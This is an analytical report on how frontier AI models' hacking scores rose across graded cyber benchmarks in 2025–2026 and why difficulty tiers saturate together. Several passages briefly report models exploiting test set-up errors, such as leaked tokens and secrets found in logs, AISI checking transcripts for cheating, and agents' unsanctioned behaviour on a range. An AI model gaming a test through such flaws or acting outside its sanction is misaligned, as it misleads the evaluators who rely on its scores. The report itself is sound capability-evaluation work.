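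Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on OpenAI's CTF tasks in August 2025. The figure is presumably for the professional tier, where o3 had scored 59% in April. The problem is that, compared directly, the two scores suggest OpenAI's newer model was less than half as good at hacking.

The change of tasks could account for the whole difference. OpenAI does not make clear whether "30–50% lower" means a proportion of the old score or percentage points. A model exactly as capable as o3 would fall from 59% to between 30% and 41% on the first reading, and to between 9% and 29% on the second. The estimate is also rough and covers all the tiers, so the drop on the professional tier could be larger or smaller. GPT-5's score of 27% is therefore compatible with it being somewhat weaker than o3, equally strong or considerably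 stronger.

Outside tests make a real decline unlikely. Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) found that GPT-5 solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 11 of 17 medium ones and 1 of 6 hard ones, according to figures OpenAI published in November. Irregular had changed its set too, so these results aren't strictly comparable with o3's either. But GPT-5 solved a larger share than o3 at every level, and o3 had solved no hard challenges. The 27% is better used as a baseline for the rise to 76% by November with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

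## Longer runs and better agent software

GPT-5 solved 27% of OpenAI's professional CTFs in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 76% in November, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). OpenAI had last overhauled the tasks in July, so this comparison avoids the change of tasks that makes o3 and GPT-5 hard to compare. But Codex-Max could also work for much longer on each task, using software that condensed its earlier work, so the rise reflects both greater skill and more time to use it.

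The score rose in two steps of similar size. GPT-5-Codex, a model for OpenAI's programming agent Codex, scored about 50% in September. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) describes it as a version of GPT-5 trained with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks, including running tests repeatedly until they passed. The first 23 points therefore came without a new base model. The other 26 came with Codex-Max, which OpenAI built on an updated reasoning model and trained to use compaction.

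By then OpenAI was reporting only the professional tier, so nobody outside the company can check whether scores on the lower tiers rose too. The case is still relevant to multi-tier jumps because longer runs and better software could raise scores on any tier where models fail because their runs are too limited.

### How compaction works

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that the Codex software repeats. The software sends the model the instructions and the task, and the model returns a command. The software runs the command, adds the output to a running record, and sends the whole record back to get the next command. The record grows each time, and a model may issue hundreds of commands.

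Compaction keeps the record from outgrowing the context window. When the record passes a set number of tokens, Codex replaces it with a much shorter one that represents the work so far, then continues from there. In an early version, users had to start compaction manually, and the model wrote an ordinary summary. Codex now compacts automatically, and the shorter record includes an encrypted item intended to preserve more of the model's understanding than a summary would.

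Codex-Max repeats this process until it finishes the task. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) reports that the model has worked on one task for more than 24 hours. Any scaffold can summarise old work, but Codex-Max was the first model OpenAI trained to continue from one context window to the next.

Hacking tasks should benefit from compaction more than most. An attacker tries many routes, most of which fail, and the commands often print long logs. A scan might print thousands of lines when only one matters, such as the one showing that a server runs outdated software. Without compaction, the useless lines stay in the record and take up space the model needs for its next attempt.

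Suppose a context window holds 200,000 tokens and each command, with its output, takes up 2,000. The model can then run about 100 commands in one window. OpenAI let Codex-Max use up to ten windows in its hacking tests. If each summary took up 10,000 tokens, ten windows would have room for about 950 commands.

A summary can also leave out something the model needs later. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, turned compaction on for every task set-up in which at least one earlier attempt had exceeded 100,000 tokens. Codex-Max did slightly better overall but worse in some set-ups. These results show that compaction doesn't reliably help on long runs, although the tests didn't involve hacking.

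### CVE-Bench and the cyber range

Scores also rose on OpenAI's other two hacking tests. On CVE-Bench, Codex-Max scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-5.1 Thinking, OpenAI's general reasoning model from the same month. OpenAI ran 34 of the benchmark's 40 tasks. It did not give the model a description of the flaw or the web application's source code, so the model had to probe the application from outside.

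OpenAI's security experts consider the flaws in CVE-Bench relatively straightforward. OpenAI uses the test to measure consistency and scores it at pass@1, the success rate with one attempt per task. The gain on CVE-Bench therefore suggests that Codex-Max also improved on easier work, and that its higher CTF score did not come only from having 12 attempts at each task.

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Thinking in December, and it scored 11 points below Codex-Max on CVE-Bench. OpenAI points out that Codex-Max can work across several context windows. The newer model lacks this ability and did worse, which is evidence that long runs help, though Codex-Max also had more specialised training in programming.

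The cyber range results are easier to compare across models because OpenAI reported results on the same four scenarios for all of them. A model passes a scenario if at least one of its 16 attempts succeeds.

| Scenario | GPT-5 | GPT-5-Codex | GPT-5.1 | Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use valid accounts to reach another machine and gain more rights | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Find a permitted channel for controlling a captured machine | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
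| Exploit a web application, steal credentials and change access rules | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Steal data from the simulated online shop | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |

GPT-5 passed none of the four scenarios, GPT-5-Codex passed the two simplest, and Codex-Max passed all four. The extra coding training therefore seems to have helped before OpenAI trained any model to use compaction.

Codex-Max also passed two of four new scenarios. It failed the most sophisticated one, in which the attacker has to gain greater privileges on a machine through an unreliable connection. OpenAI gave it partial credit on the other, Leaked Token, because it exploited a mistake in the set-up and completed only part of the intended attack.

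### Outside tests found little or no gain

Irregular, the security firm that had tested OpenAI's earlier models, found that Codex-Max was no better at hacking than GPT-5. Codex-Max solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 9 of 17 medium ones and none of the 6 hard ones. GPT-5 had solved 17, 11 and 1. The differences are small enough to be chance, but Irregular's results show nothing like the rise on OpenAI's tests.

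Irregular had the compaction software but did not make full use of it because it had too little time to experiment with it extensively. Irregular's result would be expected if Codex-Max's advantage came mainly from longer runs. OpenAI's internal safety advisers, who reviewed the evidence before release, recommended that the company keep making sure outside testers could draw out its models' full abilities.

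But the two sets of tests also differ in other ways. OpenAI uses public CTFs, whose solutions may have leaked into training, and scores them at pass@12. Irregular's challenges may have been short enough for compaction to make little difference. Irregular's result is consistent with compaction having caused the gain on OpenAI's tests, but it doesn't rule out these other explanations.

Irregular's later tests suggest that its November figures understated Codex-Max. The table shows average success rates for its three types of challenge.

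| Model | Network attacks | Finding and exploiting flaws | Avoiding detection | How Irregular ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex-Max | 37% | 41% | 43% | Limited use of compaction |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 100% | 83% | 73% | Up to 1,000 turns |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 79% | 80% | 49% | Up to 1,000 turns; automatic compaction; medium and hard challenges only |

GPT-5.2 Thinking performed at about the same level as Codex-Max in OpenAI's tests, but its success rates in Irregular's tests were much higher, and more than double in two of the three categories. GPT-5.2-Codex also did better than Codex-Max, even though Irregular left out the easy challenges. The sets of challenges weren't identical, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the way Irregular ran Codex-Max is more likely to explain much of it than a gain in skill within a month.

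Compaction may not have been what was missing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports a later comparison in which Irregular ran GPT-5.3-Codex with compaction after every 100,000 tokens. It succeeded in 86% of attempts at network attacks, 72% at finding and exploiting flaws, and 53% at avoiding detection. The older GPT-5.2 Thinking, running in Irregular's own agent software, scored 100%, 80% and 53%. Irregular's software may have suited these challenges better than OpenAI's.

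METR also saw only a small improvement from GPT-5 to Codex-Max, mostly on software tasks. It estimated Codex-Max's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. The uncertainty range for Codex-Max was wide, from 75 minutes to nearly 6 hours, but the estimate was in line with METR's existing trend.

METR tried OpenAI's Codex software and a simple scaffold with automatic compaction. Both seemed to do worse than METR's usual scaffold, and the estimated time horizon with Codex was under an hour. METR could not run them on exactly the same tasks, and it had spent much more time refining its own scaffold than the compaction one. It also gave Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget up to then, but the gains beyond 5 million were modest.

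A follow-up, METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), used a newer set of tasks and newer versions of the companies' software. METR resampled its results many times to see how often each scaffold did better. Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Anthropic's Claude Code than with METR's simple scaffold in 50.7% of the samples, so neither had a clear advantage. GPT-5 did better with Codex in only 14.5%. Raising the Claude Code budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the result.

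METR suggests the companies' products are designed for people who check in as the agent works. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more if the user wanted, although the test had no user. Software that suits programmers can therefore be a poor way to measure what a model can do alone.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), by contrast, found that very long runs helped. When it used GPT-5.3-Codex to look for unknown flaws in real software, the model was still finding new results after 50 million tokens and tens of hours. A search for flaws can keep producing results as long as flaws remain. METR's tasks have a defined end, and extra tokens help little once a model has finished or reached the limit of its skill.

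### The same model with better software

AISI's two-week scaffold experiment gives cleaner evidence, because its gain of nearly 10 percentage points came without any change to the model. AISI improved the tool the agent used to run commands, added information about common attack patterns to the agent's instructions, and reorganised the agent to handle longer tasks. Each attempt had a budget of 2.5 million tokens.

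The new scaffold also needed about 13% as many tokens as an unimproved one to reach a 25% success rate. Better software can therefore have much the same effect as more tokens. AISI did not report whether the ratio held at higher success rates. If it did, the new scaffold would do with 2.5 million tokens what the unimproved one did with about 19 million.

AISI measured the gain on its development set, a group of tasks for trying out improvements. If its staff tuned the agent to those tasks, the gain on unfamiliar ones could be smaller. AISI also reported one overall figure, which doesn't show whether the extra successes came from one difficulty tier or several.

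Better scaffolds have sometimes improved performance more than new models have. AISI compared the best models in a basic scaffold with the best complete agents on SWE-bench, a public test of software engineering. In late 2024, better scaffolding raised the average success rate by almost 40%. New models in the basic scaffold did not match the best agents built on the previous generation. The gap between the basic scaffold and the best agents had narrowed by 2025, though AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had become less important, the test was close to saturation, or developers had not yet built good scaffolds for the newest models.

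### Uneven progress after November

If a lack of compaction had been the main limit on OpenAI's models, later models that used it should have kept Codex-Max's gains. They did on the CTFs. *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (OpenAI, 2025) reports "a third jump" on the professional tier, following those from GPT-5-Codex and Codex-Max, and attributes the new record partly to compaction. But on the cyber range, the pass rate fell before it rose again.

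| Model | Pass rate, all 15 scenarios | Passes on ten comparable scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Codex-Max | 60% | 9 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 47% | 7 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 53% | 7 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 80% | 10 |

The 47% is too low because it counts as failures four scenarios that OpenAI did not run on GPT-5.2 Thinking. The model passed 64% of the 11 scenarios that OpenAI did run. The last column excludes those four scenarios and Leaked Token, which GPT-5.2-Codex solved by an unintended route that OpenAI then closed.

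Even on the ten comparable scenarios, GPT-5.2-Codex failed two that Codex-Max had passed, although both models used compaction. Chance could explain this. A model that succeeds in 5% of its attempts has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts, so it could easily pass a scenario in one round of testing and fail it in the next.

GPT-5.3-Codex's gain in February 2026 looks more like an increase in skill. It passed four more cyber range scenarios than GPT-5.2-Codex, even though both models used compaction. Its CTF score was the same, and its CVE-Bench score was 90%, compared with 87%, a difference of about three successful attempts across 34 tasks with three attempts each.

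In one of those scenarios, the model had to notice that a server was running a modified program, find a copy, work out how it functioned and use a flaw in it to take control of the server. Earlier models had succeeded only when OpenAI gave them the memory addresses they needed. GPT-5.3-Codex worked out the whole attack itself. It was also the first model to complete the scenario with the unreliable connection, where it had to keep testing which channels worked.

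Some of the model's first successes came from errors in the test. In two scenarios, it found secrets in system logs that the designers had not meant to expose. After OpenAI fixed the errors, the model solved one scenario as intended and failed the other. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity.

### What software can change without a new base model

Better agent software alone produced no measurable gain in METR's tests, a gain of nearly 10 percentage points on AISI's hacking tasks, and a gain of almost 40% on SWE-bench in late 2024. Further training of the same base model can also raise scores substantially. GPT-5-Codex scored 23 points higher than GPT-5 on the professional CTFs. Scores on a ladder can therefore rise sharply between two releases that share a base model.

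Compaction probably contributed much of the 26-point gain that followed, but not all of it. Codex-Max outperformed its predecessor on a public programming test at the same reasoning setting, while using 30% fewer thinking tokens. This suggests the model was better even without longer runs. To separate the two causes, OpenAI could run GPT-5-Codex and Codex-Max on the same CTFs, each with and without compaction, and report every difficulty tier.

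Longer runs and better software can raise scores on several tiers at once only if models are failing on those tiers for the same practical reasons, such as a full context window or a badly designed tool. They can't raise scores much on a tier that models have nearly mastered, like Irregular's easy challenges, or on one that requires skills the models lack. Scores on the tiers between those extremes are most likely to rise together, and they can rise even after a developer has finished testing, if someone builds a better scaffold for a model already in use.

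## The UK institute's four tiers and attack simulations, 2025 to 2026

AISI kept testing all four of its difficulty tiers after OpenAI had cut its own reports to a single tier, so its results include lower-tier scores from the period when top-tier scores rose. By February 2026, the leading models had fully solved the two lower tiers. That spring, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in about 70% of their attempts at tasks in the expert tier, where no model had completed a task before April 2025. Both models also finished a 32-step simulated attack that no earlier model had finished.

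### A year on the expert tier

In December 2025, AISI said models were just beginning to complete expert tasks. The best models released up to October completed apprentice tasks in about half of their attempts. At the earlier pace of roughly 2 percentage points a month, models would have needed two more years to master the apprentice tier, but new models did it in about four months. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that all leading models have been able to solve all of AISI's basic tasks since at least February 2026. "Basic" most likely means the technical non-expert and apprentice tiers, which AISI plots together.

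AISI allowed up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt on these tiers throughout, so larger token budgets don't explain the speed. Changes to the tasks or to AISI's agent software might explain part of it.

AISI built its harder tasks with two security companies, Irregular and Crystal Peak Security. A model might have to exploit an error in how a program handles memory, attack a cryptographic system, or unpack malware with disguised code. Each model gets five attempts at every task. AISI staff read the transcripts so that cheating doesn't inflate the published scores, according to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*.

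| Model | Average success on the expert tier | Standard error (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 4–10 points |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% | 5–10 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 5–11 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% | 5–11 points |

The error margins in the table are inferred from the scores. All four scores match a whole number of successes out of 105, which suggests 21 expert tasks with five attempts each. The standard error would be 4 or 5 points if the five attempts at a task were independent, and 10 or 11 points if all five always had the same result, since the extra attempts would then add no information. The actual error is between these two extremes.

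GPT-5.5's 2.8-point lead over Mythos Preview is therefore not meaningful, and The Decoder also puts it within the margin of error. The 19-point gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 is better evidence of a real difference, although with the larger errors it would be only 1.3 times its standard error. Both models attempted the same tasks, which makes the comparison more reliable than that ratio implies, and a model from a different company reached nearly the same score as GPT-5.5 within weeks.

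AISI first reported 73% for Mythos Preview and later 68.6%. The drop would mean about five fewer successes in 105 attempts, which a rerun or a small change in the task set could produce.

These scores are a large step for the expert tier, but both models still failed about three in ten attempts, so the tier was not saturated and could still distinguish a stronger model. GPT-5.5 scored 99% on the practitioner tier, which left almost no room to measure further improvement. By May 2026, three of AISI's four tiers were saturated.

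On the published numbers, the step from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 isn't a multi-tier jump. The expert score rose by 19 points, one short of the 20 that the definition requires, and the scores on the two lowest tiers had no room left to rise. The gain looks much bigger over several releases. In October 2025, the best models succeeded in half of their attempts at apprentice tasks. Six months later, the best models succeeded in about 70% of attempts at expert tasks, although AISI allowed twenty times as many tokens for those attempts.

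Success rates at the upper difficulty levels had also started to rise before April. In March 2026, AISI noted that success on Irregular's hard challenges had risen from almost zero to roughly 60%. That result gave some reason to expect a rise on AISI's expert tier too.

### Thirty-two steps through a company network

AISI's cyber ranges provide better evidence on whole attacks, and models were far from solving them at the end of 2025. On one range with nine flags, AISI tested models on each of the first three separately. Models increasingly found the easiest flag but rarely found the next two.

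AISI's paper on its ranges, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. On "The Last Ones", the attack on a simulated company network, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps with a budget of 10 million tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 with the same budget, according to a summary in 4o4 AI's *Import AI 450*.

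With 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, half of the attack. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of its 10 runs. Giving Opus 4.6 ten times as many tokens had added about as many steps as replacing it with Mythos Preview did.

The average of 22 combines two very different kinds of run. The three complete runs account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 total steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. Mythos Preview's failed runs mostly resembled the older model's runs. The difference was that some of its runs continued past the middle of the attack to the end.

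AISI found that no model completed the range with a budget below 30 million tokens. It had run some of its older models, including GPT-4o, with only 10 million. With that limit, it would have recorded a somewhat higher average for Mythos Preview but no completed attacks.

GPT-5.5 also averaged about 22 steps and finished 2 of 10 runs in the first results. AISI reported 3 of 10 in its next post. Either count supports the conclusion that the two models were about equally good at this attack on an undefended network.

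At first neither model could complete AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Both got stuck on the ordinary computer systems an attacker has to get through to reach the industrial equipment. AISI pointed out that Mythos Preview's result therefore doesn't show that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

### A stronger checkpoint under the same name

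AISI's first results for Mythos Preview came from a checkpoint it tested before the model's release. Anthropic later gave AISI a newer checkpoint. In May 2026, AISI reported that the newer checkpoint completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 runs and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. No model had completed "Cooling Tower" before.

With only ten runs, two equally good checkpoints would still differ by three or more completed runs on "The Last Ones" about a quarter of the time. The "Cooling Tower" result makes a real improvement more likely, since no model had finished that range before. Epoch AI's comparison of the two versions also suggests an improvement.

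AISI concluded that a notable jump can happen without a new model release. Epoch AI identifies the stronger of the two versions as the one Anthropic's selected partners received on 7 April. AISI published its first results after that date, but they described the weaker checkpoint. This timing matters for early warning because people who read the results in April would have underestimated a model that companies were already using.

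The change of checkpoint also affects the expert-tier comparison above. The 68.6% appears to come from the earlier checkpoint, since The Decoder reports it together with the 3 completed runs out of 10. If so, GPT-5.5 nearly tied with a version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic had already replaced.

### Why the time horizon ran out

AISI had a continuous measure as well as its tiers, the 80% time horizon, and the same two models exhausted it. The reason lies in the shape of the curve that evaluators fit. It is usually logistic, with *p* as the probability of success and *t* as the task length:

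*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b* ln *t*))

Here *a* sets how good the model is overall, and *b* sets how quickly it gets worse as tasks get longer. Setting *p* to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives the 80% horizon, e^((*a* − ln 4)/*b*).

Evaluators can only estimate *b* if the model fails more often on long tasks than on short ones. If it almost never fails on the longest tasks, *b* could be close to zero and the horizon could be almost any length. The longest task in AISI's suite takes a human expert about 12 hours. A model that solves everything up to that length might drop to 80% success on day-long tasks or only on month-long ones, and the results would look much the same in either case.

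AISI has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint solved all six on every attempt, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the token cap. AISI still plotted time horizons for both models, but with very wide upper error bars.

AISI had kept the cap of 2.5 million tokens partly so that models would still fail often enough for it to measure their abilities. The cap is low, and combined with a simple scaffold, it makes models fail long tasks they could otherwise solve. Those failures give the curve its slope and allow comparisons with older models tested in the same way. In May, AISI reported that success rates without the cap were too high for it to calculate a horizon.

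A perfect record on six tasks is also limited evidence, because a model that could solve 80% of all hacking tasks of this length would still have about a 26% chance of solving six chosen at random (0.8^6 ≈ 0.26). The results therefore don't establish that either model's 80% horizon is far beyond eight hours, and AISI would need more long tasks to find out. "The Last Ones", at about 20 hours, is longer than anything in the suite, but AISI leaves its ranges out of the calculation because it had only two.

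GPT-5.5 solved the six longest tasks on every attempt with no token cap, but failed almost 30% of its expert-tier attempts with a cap of 50 million tokens. If AISI took both sets of tasks from the same suite, most of those failures were on tasks that an expert could finish in under eight hours. How long a task takes a person and how much experience it demands are different scales, so a model can solve the longest tasks and still fail some of those that demand the most experience.

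Both models clearly exceeded AISI's latest trend, in which the horizon doubled every 4.7 months. In May, AISI could not tell whether their results were an isolated break from that trend or the start of a faster one.

### Epoch AI's combined index

Epoch AI tried to get around saturated tests by combining about fifteen hacking benchmarks to place models on a single scale. Each of AISI's four tiers counts as a separate benchmark, alongside "The Last Ones" and tests by OpenAI, Anthropic, Irregular and several academic groups. The hard tests can still measure a strong model's lead after it has saturated the easy ones.

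Since early 2025, the best scores on this scale had risen along a roughly straight line. Epoch AI estimated that the April 2026 version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that line (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), with a score the trend would have predicted for around November. It put GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months).

Both intervals exclude zero, so both models were probably ahead of schedule, but the size of the lead is uncertain. An interval of 3 to 13 months is consistent with anything from one ordinary release arriving early to a full year of progress.

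Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from tests that were far from saturated, such as ExploitGym and the related ExploitBench, in which models try to take control of the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. AISI's ranges also contributed to the lead. Several of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were nearly saturated, and the two models scored similarly on them. Epoch AI blames these early comparisons and confusion between the two checkpoints for the widespread view that Mythos Preview was nothing special.

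The index probably understates the lead because it excludes the success on "Cooling Tower". Epoch AI could not include that result because AISI had reported only the number of completed runs, not the average number of steps.

The index mostly measures the ability to build an attack from a flaw that someone has already found. Epoch AI is much less sure that Mythos Preview was a leap in finding flaws. The companies that used it reported far more of them, but they were also spending far more on the search, with up to $100 million in usage credits from Anthropic. The 7-month lead should therefore not be taken as a lead in hacking as a whole.

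### Did the faster pace hold after June?

AISI has not settled this with its own measure. Around the start of July 2026, it estimated that the 80% horizon of the leading models was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. It also found that the trend over the previous year was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. These estimates came too early to cover models released after June, and the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation because it is longer than any task in the suite as AISI described it in May. As of 26 October, AISI had listed no later update of the horizon on its blog. In July, it described the April models as some of the largest jumps it had seen since it began testing, which suggests that jumps of that size had not become common in the three months after April.

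*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) reports that four publicly released closed models, whose weights their developers keep private, had finished "The Last Ones". The two best finished in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts, and the most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, averaged 17 steps and finished once in ten attempts. By July, five released models had therefore completed a task that no model had completed before April.

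Still, 7 completed runs is hardly more than the 6 AISI had reported in May, so these results don't show that progress by the best models was still speeding up. They don't show a slowdown either, because the average of 28.5 steps is 89% of the maximum and the range was losing its ability to separate the strongest models. AISI had begun to use a new range. It compared the new range with an existing one in an exercise of 122 runs by seven models, which it later described in an account of unsanctioned behaviour by the agents.

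Evidence from elsewhere suggests that progress has continued, but unevenly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, released in June, puts the model only modestly above Mythos Preview on hacking tasks. According to Anthropic, the later Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across the company's internal hacking tests.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra brought another large rise in September. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the average success rate rose from 27% to 59% on CyScenarioBench, an Irregular test in which a model has to carry out an attack from start to finish. Mythos Preview had scored 29.2% on this test and Mythos 5 36.7%. If Irregular left the test unchanged, the best of these scores rose by 7.5 points between April and June and by about 22 points between June and September.

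On that test, the spring jump was not an isolated break. But this is a single benchmark, and percentage points are easier to gain near the middle of a scale than near either end, so the figures can't replace a time horizon for the newer models.

Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber, a graded set of challenges that uses real software and hardware without planted flaws. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the easy, medium and hard challenges. Most of the medium and hard ones remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the top tier, "Elite".

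## Why tiers fall together

A new model can raise scores on several tiers at once for three main reasons. The tiers may be close in difficulty for AI models, so one improvement is enough to pass them all. A single weakness may cause the failures on every tier, so fixing it raises scores on all of them. Evaluators also rank tasks by the experience or time a person needs, and the order of difficulty may be different for models. All three can contribute to the same jump, but they produce different patterns in the scores.

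### Tiers that are close together for a model

Exam designers use item response theory to estimate, from one set of answers, how able each test-taker is and how hard each question is. The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each test-taker one number for ability and each question one number for difficulty. The chance of success, *P*, depends only on the difference between them:

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

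A test-taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty succeeds half the time. Each extra unit of ability raises the log-odds of success, ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)), by one on every question, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

In a graded ladder, the AI model is the test-taker and each tier can be treated as a question. The table shows what happens on two imaginary ladders when a new model raises ability from −2 to 4.

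| Difficulties of the three tiers | Lowest tier | Middle tier | Top tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 and 2 | 12% → 98% | 5% → 95% | 2% → 88% |
| 0, 5 and 10 | 12% → 98% | 0.1% → 27% | 0% → 0.2% |

Ability rises by the same amount in both rows, but on the widely spaced ladder only the lowest tier saturates. For two tiers to saturate in one step, ability must start below the easier tier's difficulty (a score under 50%) and end at least ln 9, or 2.2 units, above the harder tier's (a score of at least 90%). The rise must therefore exceed the gap between the tiers by at least 2.2 units.

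OpenAI's CTF results fit this formula well. From o1 to o3, the log-odds of success rose by about 2.3, 2.7 and 2.3 on the three tiers, which is close to one common shift. The smaller steps between the two models show the same pattern.

| Rise in log-odds | High school | Collegiate | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 to o3-mini | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| o3-mini to deep research | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Deep research to o3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

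Measured in log-odds, o3 improved on deep research by about the same amount on all three tiers. In percentage points, the improvement seemed smallest on the high-school tier, at 7 points, because a score that is already at 82% has less room to rise.

On this scale, o1's scores on OpenAI's lowest and highest tiers, high-school and professional, were only 1.7 units apart. Scores rose by an average of 2.4 units from o1 to o3, more than that gap, so o3 passed 50% on every tier. To reach 90% on the professional tier as well, o3 would have needed a rise of about 4.1 units.

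These are pass@12 scores from slightly different setups, and o1's collegiate score is uncertain. The samples are also small. If each tier had about 33 tasks, each rise from o1 to o3 would have a standard error of roughly 0.65. The results are therefore compatible with a common shift, but also with a moderate difference between tiers.

The formula also does fairly well on larger sets of results. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, fitted it to 497 agents (models combined with scaffolds) and 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks. When they compared a randomly chosen success with a randomly chosen failure, the fitted formula gave the success a higher probability about 94% of the time. They warn that this measure overstates how well the formula fits. The figure was still 72% when they gave every task the same difficulty, because strong agents succeed more often.

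In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) treated an agent's ability as the sum of one number for the model and one for the scaffold. On coding benchmarks, this let them predict results for new pairings of models and scaffolds that they had already seen separately. If the two abilities do add up, a better scaffold raises the log-odds of success on every task by the same amount, which would explain how it can raise scores in several tiers without a change of model.

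A real tier contains tasks of varying difficulty, so its score rises more slowly as ability increases. Suppose half of a tier's tasks have difficulty −2 and half have difficulty 2. Raising ability from 0 to 2 moves the tier's score from 50% to 74%. If every task had difficulty 0, the same increase would move the score from 50% to 88%. A tier's score is therefore more likely to jump if its tasks are about equally hard for models.

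### One weakness behind the failures on every tier

The Rasch model describes a rise in ability without explaining it. One possible cause is that AI models become more reliable at the small steps that make up every task. If a task needs *n* steps, each succeeds with probability *p*, and any failure ruins the attempt, the chance of completing the task is *p*^*n*.

| Steps in the task | 90% success per step | 99% success per step |
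|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 82% |
| 40 | 1.5% | 67% |
| 400 | 0% | 2% |

A test of single steps would show a gain of only 9 percentage points. But the model now makes a tenth as many mistakes, so it can complete tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) gives the task length at which the success rate falls to *s* as ln *s* / ln *p*, where *p* is the accuracy on each step. For a 50% success rate, that length rises from about 7 steps to 69. The 10-, 20- and 40-step tasks all fall between those lengths, so they become feasible together, while the 400-step task remains out of reach.

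A model can gain this much without getting better at any single step. If it notices a failed step and retries it once with the same 90% chance of success, it gets past that step 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the time. This fits OpenAI's report that its reasoning models learned to recognise mistakes and try other strategies. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) also found that models had become much better at using tools and adapting to mistakes, based on transcripts of failed runs. Retries use up tokens and context, so compaction can help by removing another limit that long tasks share.

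Sinha and colleagues tested the effect of task length directly. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best model tested, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns when it had to answer without reasoning first.

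In a version of the test where models had to do many steps in a single turn, reasoning before answering greatly increased how many they could do. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without written reasoning, while R1, the reasoning version of the same model, could do more than 100 and GPT-5 could do over 2,100. If a ladder had tiers of 10, 30 and 90 such steps, the change from V3 to R1 would have raised scores on all three at once. But the task was adding numbers, which is much simpler than hacking, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

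The experiment also shows that *p*^*n* is too simple, because accuracy per step fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues planted errors in the record and found that part of the drop came from models making more mistakes when the record already contained their earlier ones. The reasoning models did not have this problem.

A model may also have a weakness that lowers its scores in every tier but affects each task only once. Suppose it formats its tool commands well enough to finish a task in only 20% of attempts. If it would otherwise succeed on 95%, 90% and 85% of the tasks in three tiers, it scores 19%, 18% and 17%. Fixing the formatting raises the scores to 95%, 90% and 85%, even though the model has learned nothing new about hacking.

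OpenAI saw a single obstacle of this kind in its simulated online shop. With only a rough plan, o3 and o4-mini got stuck at the step where the attacker has to make the web server run code. When OpenAI supplied part of the solution code, both models got past that step and often finished the attack. The code may have helped with other steps too, so the test doesn't prove this was the only obstacle.

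Results on AISI's 32-step attack on a company network also fit a few hard steps better than many equal ones. The best run in AISI's original study completed 22 steps, which AISI equated to about 6 of the 14 hours it then estimated an expert would need, so the last 10 steps would take longer than the first 22. Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 runs and completed about 18 steps on average in the seven that failed. If it were equally likely to fail at every step, that average would be about 12. Seven runs are weak evidence, but they suggest that the main difficulty came past the middle of the attack.

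### Are the failures random slips?

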